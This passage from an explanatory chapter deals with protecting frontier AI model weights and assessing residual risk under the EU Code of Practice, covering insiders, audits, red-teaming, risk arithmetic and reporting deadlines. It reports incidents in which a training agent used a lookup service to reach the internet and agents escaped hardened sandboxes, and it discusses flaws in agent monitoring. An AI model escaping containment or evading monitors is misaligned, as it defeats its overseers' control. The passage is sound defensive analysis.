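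The method still depends on the chip's design and on the approved code. If a flaw in that code lets a user read parts of the model, the weights will leak even though the signed record is correct. The chapter calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer whose chips support it poorly may decide not to use it.

Physical protection means letting only the people who need access into data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspecting these sites for unauthorised people and devices. Like the searches in RAND's SL3, these inspections may never cover boardrooms.

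### Software that uses the weights

Very few of the many people at a developer who need to use a model need a copy of its weights. A hardened interface is software that lets researchers query the model or run approved experiments without being able to take the weights. The developer authorises each person and program that needs access, rechecks the list at least every six months, and has its security team or an automated tool review the interface's code. It also limits how many people can reach the weights without using such an interface. These measures are meant to protect against disloyal staff and outsiders who have taken over a staff account.

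Output rate limiting caps how much data can leave a machine each second. It can work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose one server generates 2,000 tokens a second, which is about 8 kilobytes of text. If the cap is set at that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about four years to steal.

But a cap on each server is not enough. A popular service might run 10,000 such servers, and an attacker who controlled all of them could finish in about three and a half hours by having each send a different piece. The developer therefore also needs to monitor the total volume and the content of outgoing traffic. The cap itself needs to be in equipment that an intruder on the server cannot reconfigure.

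### Insiders

Background checks cover employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. The checks can expose a spy who applies under a false history. They are much less useful against someone who was honest when hired and whom a rival later bribes or recruits, so developers also train staff to recognise and report warning signs. The list does not include a rule that two people must approve a risky action, such as exporting weights, and a developer that expects a patient and determined insider should add one.

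The main measure against AI models that act as insiders is a sandbox. This is often a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a computer that isolates the programs inside it from the real one. The chapter's check of training data for tampering is another measure against such models.

### Having a control and knowing that it works

A company can have every control on the list without knowing whether any of them would stop a thief. Auditors therefore check whether a control is well designed, whether it is switched on, and whether it has kept working over time. A written policy can show, at most, that the control is well designed.

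This gap arose in Anthropic's test environments when a configuration error let its models reach the internet during outside evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on that configuration as its only layer of defence. The test plan included isolation, but nobody had confirmed on the day that it was in place. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to verify the set-up before every evaluation.

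Detection time alone would have overstated how well OpenAI's defences worked on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training found that a service for looking up internet addresses would forward its messages to the outside world, and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not work as planned, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* adds that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived.

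A defence that depends on a sequence of steps is less reliable than any single step. If a monitor detects 95 per cent of intrusions, staff correctly interpret 90 per cent of the alerts, and attempts to stop the intrusion succeed 90 per cent of the time, the developer stops only about 77 per cent of intrusions.

Separate barriers can let through far fewer attacks than a single barrier, but only if they don't share a weakness. Two barriers that each fail 5 per cent of the time would both fail in 0.25 per cent of attacks if they were independent. If both rely on one login server that attackers can compromise 2 per cent of the time, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 2 per cent. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an intrusion must be independent of one another. An assessor can test for independence by asking what else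 would stop working if a particular server failed.

### Outside reviews and security red teams

Developers that follow the chapter need regular independent security reviews only if their internal expertise is inadequate, and each company judges this for itself. The condition makes some sense, because the best specialists may already work at the company and every outsider with deep access adds a risk of leaks. But expertise does not make a team independent. Even a very able team can overlook a flaw in its own design, and an outside reviewer has less reason than the team to be lenient about its work.

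Outside reviews also have limits. The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer and sets the scope. A review of the main data centre will not find a forgotten copy of the weights on a partner's server. The findings describe the systems only as they were at the time of the review. Readers should check the scope and date before considering the verdict.

In security red-teaming, a company's own staff or hired outsiders attack the company to find out how far they can get. This tests the defences together, including the staff who respond to alerts. A few failed attacks are only weak evidence that the defences work. If red teams try ten times and never reach the model weights, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound also assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. A red team normally has a few weeks and may not bribe or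 threaten anyone, whereas a state can spend a year on an attack and use both bribes and threats.

With AI agents, developers can run far more of these tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to red-team its containment. OpenAI gave the agents code and configuration details and had them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI disclosed and fixed the flaws in the virtual machines. These results are useful, but a copy can differ from the live system in a setting that affects security, and a future model may find flaws that today's models missed.

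Two teams that search separately for flaws can be used to estimate roughly how many both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 100 flaws, the second finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 per cent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40 per cent of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. The teams found 140 between them, so about 60 remain undiscovered. Teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

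### Bounties, staff tests and incident records

Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. They bring in many people with different methods, and the company pays only for results. Under the chapter, their purpose is to test public-facing systems, so they provide little evidence about the security of the machines that hold the weights. A month without reports may mean that the systems are secure, that the rewards are too small to attract good researchers, or that a criminal or a government is paying more for the same flaws.

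The chapter also includes "periodic personnel integrity testing". For example, a company might have an actor offer an employee money for a file, or ask a colleague to share a login. Such tests are poor at finding spies. Suppose one of 1,001 employees is a spy, and a test catches a spy 80 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest staff. Testing everyone would flag about 20 honest people, and each flagged person would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being the spy. A trained spy would probably expect the test, and frequent tests would damage trust among other staff.

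In the chapter, integrity testing has the more modest purpose of checking whether the measures against insiders work. Without labeling anyone disloyal, a developer can learn a lot from whether the employee reported the offer, how long the report took to reach the security team, and whether an alert appeared when someone copied a decoy file.

Records of detection and response come from software that monitors each computer and the network for suspicious activity, and from the staff who follow up its alerts. They show how the defences performed in real events, as OpenAI's September record does, but they omit any intrusion that nobody detected. An empty log could mean that there were no intruders or that they evaded detection. Staging intrusions without warning the staff on duty, and counting how many they notice, helps to distinguish these cases. Replaying a past attack, as OpenAI did with the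 one on Hugging Face, is a weaker test because the defenders already know what to look for.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced large security programmes in 2026. Anthropic began its programme in April, before the summer's incidents, because it expected well-resourced attackers to want its Mythos model. It let some of this work take priority over research, paused most new product features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic admits that the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. OpenAI made most of its changes after the attack on Hugging Face, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

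On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further measures, which Mathur summarises in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy; dozens of technical staff and then over 100 more moved to safety and security work | A quarter of production engineers moved to security infrastructure, according to one unnamed source |
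| Access | Fewer people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data | Fewer permanent privileges and shared services |
| Network | Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default | Frontier training has no access to the live internet |
| Isolation | Highly restricted clusters for the most sensitive models | Stronger sandboxes for jobs that run code written by models |
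| Testing | Models probe the company's sandboxes; over 18,000 internal security issues fixed | Agents attack copies of the company's systems |

These measures fit the weaknesses that were found. Blocking outgoing traffic by default would slow a theft even if an intruder got in. Anthropic also uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, as a defence against sabotage, one of the dangers named in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. OpenAI's training system is not fully isolated, because staff need some connections to run and monitor the experiments. Agents practise browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages.

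Nearly all of this information comes only from the companies themselves, and neither appears to have published an independent audit of how well it protects its weights. The staff numbers measure effort, and they mix security with other work. Mathur's summary does not break down the 18,000 fixes by severity or estimate how many issues remain, and a company that had neglected security for years could report a similar number.

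Outside reviewers have examined some related areas. In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI and found flaws in its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes and published only a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

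OpenAI has since agreed to longer assessments by four organisations. The tasks described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern the models' behaviour and how it is monitored, not the theft of weights. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

The clearest independent evidence about the two companies' defences against outside attackers comes from the break-ins by Hacktron at OpenAI and Cathedral at Anthropic. These break-ins show that defences failed, but the evidence is one-sided because a security firm that fails to break in has little to publicise. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its systems too. Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI in the same announcement, before the testing had begun. Cathedral has shown that it can find serious flaws,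 but its results would be more convincing if it could publish them without its client's approval.

### The cost to research

Stronger security slows research and uses computing power, and both companies have given some figures. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused some training for two weeks after the July attack and restarted its largest run only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused frontier training again in September and resumed on 1 October. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

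Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei also acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models. He considers six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

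The loss of openness between colleagues is harder to measure. A researcher who can't read another team's code may repeat an experiment that has already failed, or miss the chance to spot a bug that the team overlooked. Secrecy can also keep safety researchers from noticing a problem in a project they don't know about. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted environments to protect its methods, so these problems will probably grow.

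Supporters of stronger security can answer that a theft would also shorten a developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and better security slows the developer by six weeks a year. The developer then breaks even if the added security lowers the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points a year. A developer whose risk of theft was only 5 per cent could not achieve that reduction, and would have to justify the delay by the harm that a stolen model could do to the public.

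Much of the burden also comes from moving old systems to new protections, so it should fall with time. After the July attack, OpenAI restored a limited, secure way of running code fairly quickly and then went through its remaining jobs one by one. Building security in from the start avoids some of this work, as IAPS argued, and may also prevent an emergency pause.

AI tools can reduce the work of replacing outside software. Anthropic uses Claude to help write replacements, which leaves fewer suppliers for an attacker to exploit. This also creates a risk, because fewer outsiders will have examined the new code.

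A developer can preserve much of its researchers' openness by restricting access to the model weights while letting them discuss their work freely. Most researchers need to run a model, compare results and discuss ideas, and a hardened interface allows all of that. Restricting files protects training methods less well, because someone can reveal a method just by describing it. The developer should therefore place the tightest rules on the few methods that would help a rival most.

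Controls that slow ordinary work too much can also weaken security, because staff under pressure will look for ways around them. An engineer who waits three days for permission to run a test has a strong reason to keep a private copy of the weights next time. An assessor should ask how long approvals take and how often staff request exceptions, and treat a sharp rise in either as a security warning.

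## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to proceed

Once a developer has evidence about how well its controls work, it has to estimate how much risk remains and decide whether to accept that risk. Under Measure 3.4 of the Safety and Security chapter, it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues do not specify which methods meet that standard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, reports that specialists have not agreed on this.

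### The forms an estimate can take

The chapter lets developers express an estimate in words, in numbers or in a mixture of the two.

| Form | Example | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Critical" | Whether the harm is likely, severe or both |
| Matrix in words | "Unlikely" × "high impact" | What the assessor means by "unlikely" |
| Matrix in numbers | 5–10% × EUR 100–500 million | Where in each range the risk lies, and how several risks add up |
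| Probability distribution | A curve showing how likely each level of harm is | How much of the curve rests on evidence and how much on judgement |

Verbal ratings cause the most trouble in a risk matrix, because one assessor may use "unlikely" to mean 2 per cent and another 20 per cent. Numerical ranges solve that problem, but a matrix with either words or numbers usually treats each risk separately. It can therefore fail to show that ten "unlikely" routes to theft add up to a considerable overall risk.

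A probability distribution contains the most information, but executives and officials will often see only a summary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the Code gives examples of formats but doesn't explain how to show uncertainty or the many ways harm could occur. It warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores", where people stop asking questions once they have a score.

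### Established methods

NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, was written for US federal agencies, but other organisations use it too. An assessor rates how likely an attack is and how likely it would be to cause harm. The assessor then uses one table to combine these ratings into an overall likelihood, and another to combine that likelihood with the impact into a level of risk. All the ratings run from "very low" to "very high".

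This is a quick way to sort a long list of threats, but the grades are coarse. On the guide's scale of 0 to 100, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so a developer could cut a likelihood from 75 to 25 without changing its rating. A "low" likelihood of "very high" impact and a "high" likelihood of "moderate" impact are both rated "moderate" risks. The theft of a dangerous model could therefore get the same rating as a series of minor data leaks.

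Factor analysis of information risk (FAIR) uses numbers throughout. The assessor estimates how often attackers will try, what share of attempts will succeed, and how much each success will cost. FAIR calls the share of successful attempts "vulnerability", which elsewhere in security means a weakness. If attackers make five serious attempts a year, each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, and each successful theft costs EUR 500 million, the average loss is 5 × 0.02 × EUR 500 million, or EUR 50 million a year.

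Assessors using FAIR normally give each input a range of values and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the loss could vary. Jackson and colleagues consider FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk, but point out that its designers had human attackers in mind, whose abilities change fairly slowly. It has no built-in way to trace how a new AI capability would change each stage of an attack.

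### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. To steal a model, an attacker has to take over a staff account, use it to reach the machines that hold the weights, and copy the weights out. The chances of success at these steps over a year are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

The developer has five such paths, including a supplier's software and a partner's data centre. If the paths are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. The assessor expects 1 unit of harm a year if the weights stay safe and 100 units if someone steals them. Expected harm is therefore 0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × 100 = 10.5 units.

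The developer then halves the chance that one step in every path succeeds, for instance by tightening the limits on outgoing data. Each path's chance of success falls to 1 per cent, the overall chance of theft to 4.9 per cent and expected harm to 5.9 units.

But suppose a single monitoring service guards the last step in all five paths. If the service fails and nothing else stops the copying, an attacker who reaches the last step is certain to succeed. The chance of success on each path then rises to 0.5 × 0.4 × 1, or 20 per cent, and the overall chance of theft rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

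| Situation | Chance per path | Chance of theft | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls | 2% | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| One step halved in every path | 1% | 4.9% | 5.9 |
| Original controls, shared service fails | 20% | 67% | 67.6 |

The effect on the estimate for a whole year depends on what the original 0.1 covers. If it applies only while the service works, and the service has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of theft is 0.9 × 9.6 + 0.1 × 67, or about 15 per cent. If attackers can never copy the weights while the service works, and 0.1 is the chance that it fails, the chance of theft is 0.1 × 67, or 6.7 per cent. That is lower than the 9.6 per cent estimated for independent paths, because a failure of the service affects every path in the same few years. An assessor who assumes independence can therefore estimate too high or too low, and will miss the most useful finding,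 that the developer needs a second barrier at the last step.

Steps within a path can also be linked, since an attacker who is good at the first step is probably good at the others. Suppose half the attackers are experts, with chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.19 at the three steps, and half are beginners, with chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but the average chance of completing the path is 5.3 per cent, not the 2 per cent given by multiplying those averages. Assessors can avoid this error by estimating the chance of each step among attackers who have completed the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines its steps this way, which makes the multiplication exact.

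Most current models of AI risk assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Checking every pair of inputs for dependence takes a lot of work, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and the 15 probabilities in the small example above form 105.

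Assessors can record such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each. In the example, the monitoring service would appear once, with arrows to all five paths. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks because assessors can update them as test results and incident reports come in. However, the tables grow quickly. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is poor at representing how attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

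The average can mislead. Expected harm in the example is 10.5 units, but the harm in any one year is either 1 or 100. Banks often report "value at risk" instead, which is the loss they expect not to exceed in a given share of years. With the original controls, the developer's value at risk is 1 unit at the 90 per cent level and 100 units at the 95 per cent level. A developer could make the same risk look trivial or disastrous by choosing the level, so it should also report the chance of theft and the harm from theft separately.

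### Estimates of cyber misuse since 2025

Researchers have used similar methods to estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated how an AI model's score on hacking challenges would affect criminals' chances of developing and using malicious software. Their answers implied that the models of the time, which are now long out of date, raised the likelihood of success by 5 to 10 per cent.

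In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario they multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They first estimated these factors for attackers who got no real help from AI, then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve increasingly hard tasks from two test sets, Cybench and BountyBench.

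The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. This scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

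The best AI available in late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow, so the lower estimates are poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

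Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities differed by about 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Multiplying estimates together magnifies such disagreements. If one person's estimates are twice another's for each of four factors, the result is 16 times as high.

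The study also left out defenders' responses and the safeguards on AI models, and its method handles rare, extremely damaging attacks poorly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but consider the results useful for setting priorities.

Anterola and colleagues went further and compared expected harm with a limit. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI's help. They calculated that offering a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an openly accessible public service would add $67.9 billion. Their limit was $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public service would give them.

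The comparison is rough. California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, and about 73 per cent of it comes from common crimes such as phishing. The starting figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they acknowledge adding up the types of attack as if these were separate. Even with the lowest starting figure, the total would be about $13.6 billion, so uncertainty about that figure doesn't change the finding about public access. Whether restricted access would be enough depends much more on the researchers' assumptions.

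Their method also suggests a way to estimate the harm from theft. Theft removes the restrictions on access, so an assessor could compare the expected harm under restricted access with the expected harm under open weights. This would be a better basis for the "100 units" in the worked example than a number chosen for convenience.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Under Commitment 4 of the chapter, a developer sets out in its framework the criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, to which it can add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above the model's current capability, so that the developer has already considered what a more capable model would require. The developer can use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for cyber offence or the other three risks that every developer must consider.

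Making a tier measurable takes more than attaching a number to it. Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should apply once a model's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, is distinguishable from zero. They fix the computing budget and the number of attempts in advance, because a model does better with more of either. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with their statistical method, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt would still be enough. This errs on the side of caution, which seems right for a tier that triggers safeguards, but a developer should choose it knowingly.

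Tiers also differ between companies. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack, but according to Anterola and colleagues, it triggered no protocol under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because the February 2026 version had dropped the cybersecurity category. However, Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic lists tiers for cyber offence in a separate compliance document.

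The Code sets no maximum for the risk itself, but the developer has to justify how its tiers keep each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall judgement is especially important for theft, because one stolen model could raise the risks of both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues studied 12 company frameworks and found that every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

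Developers add a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin should allow for a model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out its full abilities, and protections that attackers bypass or disable. Suppose the developer in the worked example accepts up to 15 units of expected harm. Its original estimate of 10.5 is below the limit, but expected harm would be 20 if the true chance of theft were twice as high. If the developer halved the chance of success at one step in every path, expected harm would be only 10.7 even with double the estimated chance of theft. A developer that wants to stay within the limit even if the chance of theft is twice its estimate should therefore make this improvement before it proceeds.

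A safety margin based on capability can shrink quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a tier set at half the task length considered dangerous gives less than five months' warning.

If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must reduce it before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. It may have to recall a model already on sale. Keeping a model off the market does little to reduce the risk of theft, so if that risk is too high, the developer has to secure the weights, pause training before the model becomes more dangerous, or delete the copies it cannot protect.

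### Whether the numbers are more than guesses

Critics of numerical estimates can question almost every input above. Too few thefts are on record for anyone to know that a step succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the assessor in the worked example had put the last step at 0.2 instead of 0.1, expected harm would have been about 19 units, above the limit of 15. Adding detail can make matters worse, because a model with 50 uncertain inputs looks more scientific than one with five. AI models used to estimate the risk from other AI models may also share their blind spots.

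Developers also have no good way to test the final figure. Jackson and colleagues observe that a risk model cannot be validated without real outcomes to compare it with, but people build these models to prevent such outcomes. A year without a theft provides little evidence about the risk, because such a year has a 90 per cent probability if the annual risk is 10 per cent and an 80 per cent probability if the risk is 20 per cent.

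Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the developer will decide whether to proceed even without them. A company that rates the theft risk "moderate" and launches the model has still judged the risk low enough, but outsiders cannot tell what it assumed. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that companies that do not state a limit imply one through their choice of protections. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing figures lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

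Developers can also test parts of an estimate before anyone steals a model. Suppose an assessor estimates that an attacker with access to the machines that hold the weights has a 0.1 chance of copying them out on each attempt. A red team could start with that access and try 20 times to copy out a decoy file. If the estimate were right, the team would succeed about twice on average, and six or more times only about 1 per cent of the time. Six successes would therefore be strong evidence that 0.1 was too low, but they would not clearly contradict an estimate given only as "low".

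A rough figure is often enough to choose between protections. The worked example compares halving the chance of success at one step in every path with adding filters that halve the harm from ordinary use. The two do about equal good if a theft would cause 10 units of harm, and the first does more if it would cause 100 or 1,000. The assessor therefore only needs to know whether a theft would cause well over 10 units of harm.

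An estimate must meet a higher standard when a developer uses it to decide whether to proceed. Workshop participants suggested that many current risk models may give only a lower bound because they cover a limited set of scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. The defenders of numerical estimates therefore have the better argument about recording them, but the critics are right that a single central estimate cannot justify a launch. A developer should compare the top of the plausible range with its risk limit, and separately check what would happen if a shared control failed.

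The developer should also keep its old estimates, because the chapter says the safety margin should account for how accurate similar assessments have been. If red teams have succeeded three times as often as the assessors predicted, the next estimate needs a margin of at least a factor of three.

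## How assessments are reported, reviewed and updated

Once a developer decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it must explain the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. It writes the report before releasing the model and revises it when circumstances change. The developer also reviews its Safety and Security Framework, which governs how it assesses all its models. Each document has its own schedule, but an incident or a new ability can prompt an earlier review.

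### What the Model Report contains on security

Under Measure 7.3 of the Safety and Security chapter, the security part of a Model Report describes:

- the Security Goal
- all the security mitigations in place
- how these mitigations meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or with guidance such as RAND's report on model weights
- why any substitute for a listed measure achieves the same objective.

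Explaining how the protections meet the goal takes the most work. Suppose a developer wants to stop a criminal group from stealing a model's weights, and lists encryption, background checks and a cap on outgoing data. The list alone does not show that the group would fail. The developer could add that copying the weights out under the cap would take years, and that a red team with access to the server tried for a month to get around the cap and failed.

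In other parts of the report that matter for security, the developer justifies accepting the risk, states its safety margins, and says when its reasoning would no longer hold. It also compares the risk with all protections in place to the risk from the model at its full abilities, which helps a reader judge what a thief would gain by stealing the model. Finally, it describes any new protections it plans for the versions it expects to develop over the next six months.

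Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, and the reviewers keep control over publishing their findings. But only developers without adequate in-house expertise need regular outside reviews, so there may be nothing to attach. A developer that used no outside evaluator to test its model has to justify that choice, but the measure has no matching rule for security reviews. An official who receives a report with no security review attached should therefore ask why.

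### Who sees the report

The developer normally sends the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market, and sends updates within five business days of confirming them. It may redact only what national security law requires it to. This exception could hide some of the most important details. For example, an American company that protects its weights with help from US intelligence agencies might be unable to tell European officials how it would stop a foreign state from stealing them.

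A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must explain why the developer is proceeding and describe any material changes in the wider risks, but it can leave out the security measures. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before officials receive a description of how the developer protects it.

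The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would weaken their protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a Model Report describes the assessment's results and the safety and security mitigations at a high level.

### The six-month and 12-month clocks

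A developer updates the Model Report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. It also assesses its framework at least every 12 months, counting from the model's release. In that assessment, the developer checks whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed its own rules. It lists any lapses, explains why they happened, and plans remedies for any that could happen again.

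Suppose a developer releases its best model on 1 February 2027. It updates the Model Report by 1 August and assesses its framework by 1 February 2028. If a new tool planned for 1 May would materially change what the model can do, the developer has to finish a full assessment and update the report before customers get the tool. The next six-month update would then be due on 1 November.

The developer can skip a six-month update in three cases:

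- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The exception for unchanged models makes more sense for misuse than for theft. A model may stay the same for a year while attackers get better tools and the developer copies the weights to three more data centres. The developer would then have to notice for itself that its old reasoning no longer held.

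### Events that call for an earlier review

A developer updates its Model Report early if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. This may happen if the model becomes more capable through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. It may also happen if customers start using the model in new ways, or if researchers find that the original tests were unreliable. Serious incidents and near misses also count, including those at another company that involve a similar model.

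Suppose an engineer discovers that a server holding the model's weights was open to the internet for two days. The logs show that nobody connected, so this was a near miss. But the developer had assumed that every copy of the weights was in guarded storage, and now has to ask how many others it has overlooked.

Weakened protections are a listed example of grounds for an early framework assessment but not for an early Model Report update, although the general test for an update still covers them. A developer can remove any doubt about whether an update is needed if its report names specific failures that would overturn its reasoning, such as a red team reaching the weights.

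The chapter requires most of these updates within "a reasonable amount of time" rather than by a fixed deadline. But if the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before the changed version goes on sale.

### Lighter tests between full assessments

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they describe and justify in their frameworks. The tests can be fully automated and do not have to meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations.

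For example, a developer might run 100 automated hacking tasks each time the computing power used for training doubles. If the model solves 12, then 14, then 31, the last result should prompt deeper tests or a full assessment. A developer that waited for the pre-release assessment might learn of the jump months later, having protected the model's weights too weakly until then.

These tests measure the model and not the protections around it, so it would be sensible to add a short security check at the same points. Staff could compare the register of weight copies with what is in storage, review who has gained access since the last check, and look for open alerts.

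### Deadlines after a serious incident

Developers that follow the chapter send a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
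| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. For a theft, the chapter's definition covers unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, so the thief need not have copied anything.

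Suppose a developer learns on 10 March that its model took part in a serious breach.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The clock starts |
| 15 March | First report | Five days later |
| 12 April | Interim report | Four weeks after the first report |
| 1 May | The developer resolves the incident | No second interim report, which would have fallen on 10 May |
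| 30 June | Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, and what the developer has done or recommends. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. If the developer learned on 20 March that the breach had also irreversibly disrupted a power company, it would have to report that by 22 March.

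There is no overall time limit. If the same incident took until 1 September to resolve, the developer would send six interim reports and could deliver the final one as late as 31 October. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related risks. The developer is the first to judge whether it has done so.

Counting the deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also gives more time to one that monitors its models badly. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, nine days after the first break-in, so its five-day limit would have ended on 25 July. Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express. OpenAI published its first account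 on 21 July, so if the officials' account is right, it told them well within the limit.

### The AI Office's first requests

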